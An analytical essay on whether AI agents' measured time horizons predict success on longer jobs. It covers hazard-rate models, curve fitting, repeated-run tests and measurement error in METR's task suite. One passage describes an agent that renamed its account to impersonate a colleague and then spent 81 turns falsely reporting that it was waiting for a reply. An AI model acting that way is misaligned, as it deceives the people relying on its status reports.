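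Epoch's results are better evidence about which kinds of work are hard than about how often models fail. The sample is small and comes from one organization. Epoch also removed a task that involved making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. Leaving out work that a model already does well lowers the average score. But newer models didn't change the overall verdict. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November tests of those two models and four others. None of the six, which included the two at the top of Epoch's own index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

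OpenAI's internal figures also suggest this. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later it announced a 46% success rate for unaided work on two-to-four-hour tasks. The announcements used different measures, but they are easy to reconcile if clear task definitions and human direction make a great deal of difference.

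Udinmwen reports success rates of 79% on checks of training runs and about 25% on complex code, a difference of a factor of about 11 in the odds of success. On the running example's curve, a task would have to become about 20 times longer for the odds to fall that much. If the two kinds of work take people similar amounts of time, the manager can predict success better from the kind of job than from whether it takes two hours or two days.

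METR's November 2026 update included tasks that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Designing a good evaluation can take a researcher a long time, so length may account for part of the first failure. Scoring an argument is much quicker, so the second result is clearer evidence that the kind of task matters. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

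### Does similar growth solve the problem?

However, models have been improving at similar rates even in domains where they perform very differently. In METR's July 2025 comparison, time horizons in software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months. Horizons in visual computer use were growing about as fast but were roughly two years behind. Self-driving horizons were doubling more slowly, about every 20 months, but METR found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential. A company whose jobs are too messy for today's model may therefore only need to wait for a later one.

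That reply concerns successive models, but the manager is asking about a single model. It helps the manager only if it implies that changing the kind of task shifts the success curve without altering its shape. Then the team could run some short messy tasks, measure how much worse the model does on them than on short clean ones, and apply the same penalty to long tasks.

In the one-hour example, the odds of success are 3.5 times as high on clean tasks as on messy ones. Suppose the same ratio holds at sixteen hours, where the running example's curve predicts 16% success for a mix that is 80% clean. The model would succeed on about 18% of clean sixteen-hour tasks and 6% of messy ones. For the manager's jobs, which are 80% messy, the prediction would be about 8.5%, roughly half the curve's 16%.

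The video results show that the shape of the curve can also change. In its July article, METR says it doesn't know whether the gap between benchmarks and real tasks is a constant factor or a difference in growth rates. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the task lengths in OpenAI's internal data grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark-based projections implied. This argument relies on the same rough conversion as Naam's other estimates, but it is a reason not to treat the gap as fixed.

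A vague goal could also do more damage on a long job than on a short one. On a two-day job, an agent may build many hours of work on a misreading before anyone notices. If the odds ratio between clean and messy tasks grew from 3.5 at one hour to 10 at sixteen hours, the prediction for the manager's jobs would fall from 8.5% to just under 6%. The team can check for this within the tested range by comparing the ratio on 15-minute tasks with the ratio on two-hour tasks. If it is already growing there, the 8.5% is probably too high.

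## Do failures build up step by step as tasks get longer?

If the team knew why long jobs fail, it would have to guess less about how the penalty for messy work changes with job length. Knowing the cause is also a better reason to extend a success curve to longer jobs than a good fit to the data, because whatever makes two-hour jobs fail may well make sixteen-hour jobs fail too.

The simplest mechanism treats a task as a chain of n steps. If the model must get every step right, and succeeds at each with probability p whatever happened before, its chance of finishing is

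p^n

If each step succeeds independently 99% of the time, the chance of completing every step correctly falls to one half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, it falls to one half after 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that a gain in per-step accuracy too small to notice on short tests can make a model far better at long tasks.

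Suppose a sixteen-hour job consists of eight two-hour jobs in a row, and failing any one of them means failing the whole job. A model that succeeds at half of the two-hour jobs would then finish one sixteen-hour job in 256, or about 0.4%, while the team's fitted curve predicts 16%.

### A constant risk per minute

Real jobs don't come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gets around this by measuring risk per minute of human time. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task, given no failure so far, and Ord assumes that it stays constant. Let it be λ per minute. If we cut a task of t minutes into n equal pieces, the model gets through each piece with probability of about 1 − λt/n, and through all of them with probability (1 − λt/n)^n. As the pieces shrink, this approaches

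p = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. However long the agent has already survived, its chance of surviving another h minutes' worth of work is one half. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, and it makes no difference whether someone describes the task as one 60-minute job or six 10-minute ones.

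This curve has only one adjustable number, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. Setting p to 0.8 gives

t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32h

A constant hazard therefore implies that the 50% horizon is about 3.1 times the 80% horizon for every model. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in their study, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise in the data. More recent models are further from the prediction: the slopes that Zhao fitted for ten leading models on METR's 228 tasks imply ratios from 4 to almost 10.

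### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Ord's formula becomes a Weibull curve if we add a second number, κ:

p = exp(−ln 2 × (t/h)^κ)

The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. The exponents of 0.6 to 0.9 that made Curve B plausible came from Hamilton (2026), who found κ below 1 for every model in METR's data. At 0.6, the value used for Curve B, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed task time doubles. For the people who attempted the tasks, κ was about 0.37. Hamilton interprets this difference to mean that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while AI models make random errors throughout.

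In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate, mainly because every model's κ was below 1. If the hazard falls, agents do better than the half-life formula predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. Ord was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon. A lower κ, closer to that of humans, would produce this pattern, but the model's κ was similar to that of other models.

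But a success curve can have this shape even if the hazard never falls during any task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for the model and half are hard. The hazard is constant during each task, with a half-life of ten hours on easy tasks and 30 minutes on hard ones.

| Human time for the task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 97% | 50% | 73% |
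| 2 hours | 87% | 6% | 47% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 0.002% | 29% |

Average success falls more slowly than one constant hazard would predict because hard tasks stop contributing successes as they get longer, and nearly all the successes at eight hours are on easy tasks. Starting from 73% at 30 minutes, a constant hazard would give 29% at two hours and under 1% at eight. The true averages are much higher, so an analyst who saw only the averages could mistakenly conclude that the model becomes more reliable as it works.

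Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao shows that some mixture of constant-hazard tasks can exactly produce any logistic success curve with a slope of 1 or less, and any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less. When Zhao simulated such a mixture and fitted a Weibull curve to the results, κ was 0.53, below Hamilton's range for leading models, even though the hazard was constant on every simulated task.

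In Zhao's model, the κ of the individual tasks can't be lower than the slope of the overall logistic curve, so if that slope is above 1, the hazard within tasks must be rising. If the slope is below 1, as in Curve A, the hazard could be rising, falling or constant.

The explanations also imply different chances of success when a failed job is retried. In the mixture above, the chance drops from 47% on the first attempt to 16% on the second, whereas it would stay the same if all two-hour jobs were alike. The team can learn which explanation is closer to the truth by running the same tasks more than once.

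### What repeated runs add

Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. This makes a mixture plausible but doesn't show how the hazard varies within a task.

Zhao found a way to test this with pairs of runs. If a task has a constant hazard λ, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is

e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−λ × 2t)

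If the hazard λ is constant during a task, the chance that two independent runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task of the same kind that is twice as long. This holds for every value of λ, and so for any mixture of easy and hard tasks. The curve for two successes out of two must therefore be the ordinary success curve shifted by exactly one doubling of task length. If the hazard rises during a task, doubling the length more than doubles the accumulated risk, and the shift is less than one doubling. If the hazard falls, the shift is more than one doubling.

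In the running example, the model succeeds at 50% of two-hour tasks. If the hazard is constant, it should succeed twice in a row on 36.5% of them, which is Curve A's value at four hours. The figure is 33% if the hazard falls within each task (κ = 0.8) and 43% if it rises (κ = 2).

Zhao applied the test to two releases of METR's data. No model's 95% interval for the shift was entirely above one doubling, so the data give no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. In the older release, with 170 tasks, the intervals for all five leading models were entirely below one doubling. GPT-5's estimated shift was 0.30 doublings (interval 0.12 to 0.54), which means it succeeded twice in a row about as often as it would succeed once on tasks 23% longer. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that required four successes out of four. With a constant hazard, this requirement should make the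 50% horizon four times shorter, but on average across models it became only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

At face value, these results suggest that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, but they depend on several conditions that the data can't confirm. Runs of the same task must be independent. If a server fault makes several runs fail together, their outcomes agree more often, which looks like a rising risk. To reduce this problem, Zhao repeated the analysis on the older release using only pairs of runs from different batches, and the five intervals stayed below one doubling. The mix of easy and hard tasks must also be the same at every length, the single-run curve must be logistic, and METR must not have chosen which tasks to rerun based on how earlier runs went.

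The results are less clear for the newer release, which has 228 tasks. Nine of the ten leading models had intervals below one doubling in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks whose human times METR had measured. Fewer tasks mean wider intervals, which may explain part of the change. The typical estimate also moved closer to one doubling, and Zhao could not determine why.

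Even if all these conditions hold, applying the result to what happens during a task requires the untested assumption that a long task behaves like a short one continued. METR's data never include the same task at two lengths. The eight-hour job of writing code for a graphics processor involves different work from the 56-minute data-conversion script, and it may be harder from the first minute. If difficulty grows faster than human time from one task to the next, the pairs of runs will show the same pattern as a rising hazard, even if the agent is just as reliable in the eighth hour as in the first. METR cautioned in its January 2026 note that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently.

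Zhao suggests running an agent several times on nested versions of one task. The team could divide a sixteen-hour job so that its first two, four and eight hours each end in something a person can grade. It could also plant a mistake in the agent's earlier work and see whether the agent notices.

### Counting errors one step at a time

Researchers have run such experiments on artificial tasks in which every step is simple and a program can check it. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

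The open models tested had 4 billion to 32 billion parameters and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Nearly all got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model had lost track of the total in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, and Sinha and colleagues tested two explanations. The growing text might make each lookup harder, or the model's own earlier mistakes might make new ones more likely. They replaced the record of the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the record. Length alone barely reduced the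 accuracy of very large models, but errors in the record still reduced it.

This effect can make the hazard rise, but it may not apply to the models companies use now. It disappeared in versions of the Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its error rate was about one in 10,000 steps. There are many more ways to go wrong in a programming job than in a sum, so we can't infer much from this figure about how many programming steps GPT-5 could do.

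Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, had models repeat one operation many times in a single answer, such as replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. The models, which included GPT-5, had no tools. For all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell faster with length than it would if the error rate per step were constant. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant error rate, can't explain this, because it would make accuracy fall more slowly than exponentially. But the error rate may not have risen during each answer, since a longer string might make every letter harder to get right, including the first.

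*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored each step separately in a 400-step bookkeeping task. For each record, Qwen3-8B had to keep a count, add two numbers and flag any code that had appeared before. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, and its error rate on the current record's code and sum was roughly stable. Its error rate on repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the task to 1.1% in the second.

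Extrapolating from the first 200 steps would have greatly underestimated that increase. Seven of the 20 runs had at least one mistake about repeated codes in those steps. At the same rate, about four of the other 13 would have had one by step 400, but 12 did. The model recognized codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier about as well late in the task as early on. But the later steps also included codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could not occur near the start, and the model flagged new codes as repeats more often late in the task.

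Serval also inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The counter, which had been perfect, then failed in all 20 runs. A low error rate in a test without such text may therefore not hold in a workplace where an agent reads long logs and unrelated messages.

### Errors the agent could still correct

The formula p^n assumes that one error ruins the task, but agents, like programmers, can fix their errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace what went wrong in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the original error appeared before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

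The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run. That seems to support a falling hazard, but the figure also depends on how long the agent keeps running after a fatal mistake. In another team's experiment that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Those idle turns lengthened the run, which makes the error look early. Also, all 95 runs had failed, so they don't show how often an agent gets through the early part safely.

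Longer tasks may give agents more chances to recover from mistakes. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares runs by how closely they kept to the set of tools that successful runs used. It reports that departing from this set did less harm on longer tasks, though the correlation was weak (−0.25).

### More parts or harder parts?

A long task may also fail because it contains one part that the model can't do. Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, builds a model in which only the hardest part matters. Each task draws a number of random difficulties in proportion to its length. Each AI model draws random numbers too, and a more able one draws more of them. The AI succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. If the AI draws m numbers and the task draws n, each of the m + n numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so

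p = m / (m + n) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

Hilton's model predicts a logistic curve with a slope of exactly 1 and explains why the curve should be logistic. Ord's formula only resembles a logistic curve. In Hilton's model, doubling a task's length from the 50% horizon reduces the success rate to 33%, compared with 25% under a constant hazard.

Hilton checked the prediction against METR's early data, where the slopes for AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13. Most were a little below 1, as expected if errors in the human times flatten the curve. Zhao's estimates for the newer release fit less well, implying slopes of about 0.67 for GPT-5.2 and 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6. For the prediction to hold, measurement error would have to flatten the curve much more for these models.

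Hilton acknowledges that the model ignores failures on easier parts, just as Ord's ignores recovery from small errors. In reply, Ord suggested a model in which the agent must pass challenges of varying difficulty in sequence. If they are all equally hard, this becomes the constant-hazard model, and if one is much harder than the rest, the outcome depends on that one.

If a single hard part decides the outcome, repeated failures should occur at the same place. Tests of agents that control robots provide some evidence for this. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) reports that different agents tend to fail a given task at the same stage. Among tasks with a clear most common failure stage in both of the test's settings, that stage matched across settings in 81% of cases, compared with 49% expected by chance. However, it was usually the first stage, which an early peak in the hazard would also explain.

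The parts of a long task can be difficult for different reasons. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* mentions that many of METR's long tasks are cryptography or machine-learning problems that require specialist knowledge. The author doubts that this explains failures on METR's tasks, because models know these fields well, but thinks it may explain many failures on large tasks elsewhere. If so, the manager should find out what knowledge a two-day job requires before counting its steps.

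Ududec, of the UK's AI Security Institute, has tried to allow for both more steps and harder ones. In a talk, Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, writes the chance of success as

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ = exp(−(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ))

where pᵢ is the chance of doing step i well enough, given that the earlier steps went well, and sᵢ = −ln pᵢ. The formula holds for any task that requires every step, whether or not the steps are independent or equally hard. It becomes a prediction only with an assumption about how fast the sum grows. If the sum is proportional to the number of steps, the result is Ord's model. If it grows as some other power of that number, the result is a Weibull curve. Ududec estimates the power from METR's data and lets the sum also depend on the model and the task.

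METR's logistic fit left a pattern unexplained, in which groups of models did better or worse than predicted on the same tasks. Ududec's fit removed that pattern but not a similar one among tasks. Results on some tasks still rise and fall together for reasons that neither fit captures. Ududec also does not define what counts as a step, so nobody can yet measure the individual probabilities and use them to check the fitted sum.

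### What the accounts predict for long jobs and high reliability

Each curve in the next table gives the running example's model a 50% horizon of two hours. The rows for constant and rising hazards assume that all tasks of the same length are equally hard.

| Account | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success at 16 hours | Success at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising hazard (κ = 2) | 14 minutes | 68 minutes | practically zero | practically zero |
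| Constant hazard | 1 minute 44 seconds | 39 minutes | 0.4% | 0.0001% |
| Hardest part decides (slope 1) | 1 minute 13 seconds | 30 minutes | 11% | 4.8% |
| Weibull curve (κ = 0.6) | 6 seconds | 18 minutes | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Logistic curve (slope 0.8) | 23 seconds | 21 minutes | 16% | 8.3% |

The accounts disagree just as badly at high reliability. Someone who needs 99% reliability could give the model 14-minute tasks under one account but only six-second tasks under another. Ord reports that, on METR's data, the 99% horizon from the Weibull fit is one-twentieth as long as that from the logistic fit, and that the data don't show which fit to prefer.

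The team can rule out some rows without building longer tasks. At 30 minutes, a constant hazard predicts 84% success, while the logistic curve predicts 75%. Results on 200 different half-hour tasks would usually be enough to choose between them. The last two rows are much harder to separate because they are curves A and B, which nearly coincide up to two hours.

The team could learn more about how its model fails from repeated runs and graded checkpoints. A mechanism that correctly predicted results on four-hour and eight-hour jobs would deserve some trust on sixteen-hour jobs, unless those involve steps that the shorter ones don't.

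## How well have time-horizon measurements predicted success on longer tasks?

METR's time horizons are the best public record for checking predictions of success on longer tasks. METR has applied the same basic formula to more than two dozen models, published the results, and had to build longer tasks as the models improved. Each success curve it fitted also implied success rates for tasks longer than any in its suite at the time.

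### A suite with few long tasks

Most of these results come from version 1.1 of the suite, which METR released in January 2026. It has 228 tasks in 79 families. Sixty-six are very short software tasks, 157 are from a broader collection called HCAST, and five are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that 31 of the tasks take a person eight hours or longer, compared with 14 of the 170 in the previous version. Only five take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30.

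About four people typically attempt each task. When too few of them succeed, METR uses expert estimates of how long the task takes. These estimates are much more common for long tasks, because paying several engineers for days of work that they may not finish is expensive. A statistician who works with METR, commenting on *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, said that about five of the 30 longest tasks have measured human times.

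A handful of tasks gives only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model solves three out of five, its true rate on tasks of that length could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. METR gets a narrower range for the longest tasks by fitting one curve to results from tasks of all lengths, so results on tasks of a few minutes or an hour help determine the curve's prediction at 20 hours. Most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less, and METR had already concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it had to build much longer ones.

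### Two models at the edge of the suite

Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, was the first model whose estimated 50% horizon approached the length of the longest tasks in the suite. The estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it is an extrapolation from the fitted curve.

Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. When a model solves many of the hardest tasks available, the data give little information about where its success rate falls below 50%. Its 50% horizon is then partly an extrapolation, whereas for earlier models it was in the middle of the tested range.

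In May, METR reported a horizon of "at least" 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It also began warning readers about measurements above 16 hours. "At least" can mislead, because the interval extends well below 16 hours, so the data don't rule out a shorter horizon. But stopping at 16 hours was sensible, because only five tasks were that long or longer.

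The choice of tasks also makes a large difference to horizons near the upper end of the suite's range. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks. In an analysis for METR in March 2026, Alexander Barry left out the public tasks, and the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most models, the change was within 5% to 10%.

The RE-Bench tasks account for almost all of this drop. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one that Opus 4.5 had always failed, and on three others the success rate rose from between 25% and 50% to between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorization. Barry thinks Opus 4.6 is just very good at optimization problems like these. If so, its 12-hour horizon depends partly on how many of METR's long tasks are optimization problems.

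### Failures on easy tasks change predictions for hard ones

Barry also refitted the results for Opus 4.6 with eleven other methods. Some gave all models the same slope or allowed a small chance of failure even on trivial tasks. Others dropped the formula and, for example, averaged the results of all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. Across the reasonable methods, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon, which suggests that METR's standard curve for this model is too shallow.

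The cause is at the other end of the suite, where models occasionally fail very easy tasks. A logistic curve fits such failures poorly. METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable, which is the one with the smallest total penalty when each result adds −ln p and p is the probability the curve gave that result. A failure on a task where the curve predicted 50% success adds 0.69, while a failure where it predicted 99.9% adds 6.9, ten times as much. Failures on easy tasks therefore make the fitted curve shallower, which lowers its predicted success on those tasks. The curve must still pass near the results for tasks of a few hours, and a shallower curve through those points falls to 50% at a longer task length. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve there.

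To show how much this matters, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The altered results are at least as good as the real ones on every task, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Those figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.95. The new slope and horizon give the following predictions.

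| Human time for the task | Curve from the real results | Curve with no failures under 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 2 hours | 75% | 81% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 48 hours | 30% | 17% |
| 100 hours | 22% | 9% |

Suppose two models perform equally well, except that one sometimes fails easy tasks and the other never does. The fitted curve would give the model that never fails them a much worse forecast for 48-hour tasks. That forecast isn't credible, because failures on one-minute tasks may come from a misread instruction or a formatting error, and they are weak evidence of how well a model can work on a two-day problem. Anyone who extends a fitted curve past its data should check how much of its slope comes from such failures.

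METR made a related mistake in its own software. Until March 2026, its fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

In Barry's cross-validation, giving every model the same slope worked best, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each model added more noise than information. A team with few long tasks could therefore use the slope estimated from other models, though the cross-validation included no 48-hour tasks.

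### How long is a 20-hour task?

The difficulty measure is also imprecise. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts have durations within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of 4.

Random errors of this size bias the results at the long end. Suppose METR records a task as taking 24 hours. The true time might be 12 hours or 48, but METR builds far more 12-hour tasks than 48-hour ones, so 12 is the better guess. The tasks recorded as longest are therefore disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated, and a model that solves them gets too much credit. Some tasks recorded as short are really long, and failures on those lower the 80% horizon.

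The size of the effect is uncertain. When Barry capped all task lengths at eight hours, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by only 10% to 15%. Simulation extrapolation, another method, suggests a larger correction. It adds artificial noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and assumes that removing the real noise would have the opposite effect. For Opus 4.6, adding about as much noise as the data already contain increased the 50% horizon by roughly 57% on average. Dividing 12 hours by 1.57 gives a corrected horizon of about 7 hours 38 minutes.

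This is another extrapolation beyond the data, as Barry acknowledges. Some of the artificially noisy datasets gave no increase in the horizon, while others more than doubled it, so the true correction for leading models could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Still, after the correction, four curve shapes all gave Opus 4.6 a horizon between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. With only the private tasks, they gave a little over five hours. The curve shapes may have originally disagreed largely because they respond differently to mislabeled tasks.

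In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found an error in the opposite direction. METR's average human completion times include only people who finished the task. If two engineers finish in three hours and two give up after eight, the recorded length is three hours, even though the task would probably take an average engineer longer. Accounting for failed attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer. Including the uncertainty in human times also widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

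The rate at which horizons grow from one model to the next changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor multiplies every model's horizon by that factor too. The growth rate could be affected if stronger engineers worked on METR's harder tasks, because METR would then have underestimated the lengths of those tasks more than others. This can't be checked with the public data, so ErnestScribbler asked METR for the records.

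A shared error is also harmless to a prediction for one model if the longer tasks have the same error. If METR's contractors take twice as long as the manager's engineers at every task length, the team can convert all the times and keep its curve. But the errors can differ if the short tasks were timed and experts guessed the times for the long ones. Suppose the experts estimate 100 hours for a job that contractors would finish in 50. The first curve in the table predicts 22% success at 100 hours and 30% at 50, so an analyst who expected 22% might see the model succeed about 30% of the time and wrongly conclude that the trend had broken.

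### A typical task and a random one

In the February 2026 reanalysis, Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. The argument depends on what an 80% success rate means. It can mean that the model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of typical difficulty for its length, or on a task picked at random from all tasks of that length. The two differ because tasks of equal length vary greatly in difficulty.

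Suppose a third of one-hour tasks are as hard for the model as typical 15-minute tasks, a third are typical, and a third are as hard as typical four-hour tasks. The model succeeds on 96%, 80% and 40% of the tasks in these groups, respectively. Its 80% horizon for typical tasks is one hour, but its chance of success on a random one-hour task averages only 72%, because the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. When success on typical tasks is 50%, the two effects cancel, so both definitions give the same 50% horizon.

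For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Moss estimated about 21 minutes for typical tasks and less than one minute for random ones. In the comments, METR researchers replied that their curve describes something close to a random task, because they fit it to all the results at each length, from both easy and hard tasks. Moss admitted being wrong to say that METR's method describes typical tasks, but did not accept that it fully describes random ones.

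The tenfold gap is probably an overestimate. The statistician who commented on the long tasks had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. The statistician calculated these horizons using only tasks with measured human times, while Moss also included tasks with guessed times. Errors in those guesses look like real differences between tasks, so the tasks seem more varied in difficulty than they are.

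The distinction matters for long jobs too, but in the opposite direction. In the illustration, the model would solve 10% of typical sixteen-hour tasks. If the same spread holds at that length, it would solve 17% of random ones, because a third of them are only as hard as typical four-hour tasks. The manager wants the rate for random jobs, which depends heavily on what share of long jobs are unusually easy. That share is hard to estimate from 30 tasks when most of their lengths are guesses.

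### Equal multiples, unequal steps

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty in METR's suite barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, which can make extrapolations inaccurate even within the suite. Suppose the suite had ended at two minutes, and a model with a slope of 0.8 solved half of the two-minute tasks. Its curve would predict 10% success on 30-minute tasks, but if difficulty doesn't increase over that stretch, the real figure would be close to 50%. A team that had tested only between 2 and 30 minutes would have made the opposite mistake, because its nearly flat curve would have predicted far too much success on five-hour tasks.

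Over some range of task lengths, difficulty hardly changes with length, so a small gain in ability produces a large gain in the horizon. An AI with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon, whatever the length of the task. Allowing for this flat stretch substantially changed the estimated 50% horizons of six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, moving some estimates outside METR's 95% interval.

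Nguyen and Fithian also noticed that their estimates of the AIs' underlying ability are almost identical to METR's published horizons, once both are put on the same scale. These ability estimates match METR's horizons better than the horizons from their own model do. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's method may be measuring general ability at software tasks, which would make the horizon partly a label for a level of ability. This supports using horizons to rank models more than it supports reading "16 hours" literally, as the length of task a model completes half the time.

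The curve could bend again beyond 30 hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, about that of Opus 4.6, would succeed on 20% of 160-hour tasks if difficulty keeps rising at the same rate. It would succeed on about half of them if difficulty stops rising at 16 hours, and on about 6% if difficulty rises twice as fast from there. METR's measurements on version 1.1 are compatible with all three scenarios.

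Cotra gives a reason to expect a flat stretch. Several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. But people usually plan a month-long software project and divide up the work. If very long projects are mostly made up of shorter ones, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing others.

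Cotra doubts that this will work completely, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole might take two months. But the argument still weakens the case for measuring difficulty at every scale by the hours one person would need. One of Cotra's colleagues proposed instead using the calendar time a large team would need.

### What the longer tasks can test

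METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, is the first to extend the measurements well beyond the old task suite. On its longer software tasks, horizons double about every 3.6 months. In the original plot, they doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America.

The agreement is encouraging. If difficulty had stopped rising with length just beyond the old suite, horizons should have jumped when models reached that region, and a sudden increase in difficulty should have stalled them. But a doubling time combines two things:

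doublings per month = ability gained per month / difficulty added per doubling of task length

A steady doubling time is only modest evidence that the old relation between task length and difficulty continues, because faster gains in ability could offset a change in that relation. Suppose models gain one unit of ability every four months and each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty. Horizons then double every four months. They would still do so if models started gaining two units every four months and each doubling beyond 30 hours added two units of difficulty. The faster gains, at least, are plausible. Newsroom America mentions another METR study, from November, which found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

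A direct test of the success curve compares the same model on both sets of tasks. For Opus 4.6, the curve from the old suite predicts 30% success at 48 hours and 22% at 100. If its real success rates were close to 17% and 9%, the steeper curve in the earlier table would have predicted them better, even though it came from altered data. Telling 22% from 9% with reasonable confidence takes results on about 50 different 100-hour tasks, ten times as many tasks as version 1.1 had at 16 hours or longer. The task lengths would also have to be accurate. If the true lengths were between 25 and 400 hours, the same curve would predict success rates anywhere from 39% down to 11%.

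If Mythos Preview's time horizon is at least 16 hours, as estimated, it should solve at least half of a new set of 16-hour tasks of the same kind. This is a weaker prediction, but it is easier to test. Twenty or thirty such tasks would be enough to reveal a large error, and the result wouldn't depend on the shape of any curve beyond 16 hours.

### The forecast that was too slow

Cotra's January 2026 forecast is a test of how well the trend across models predicts later horizons on its own. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon on METR's suite, about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent growth might have been faster, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

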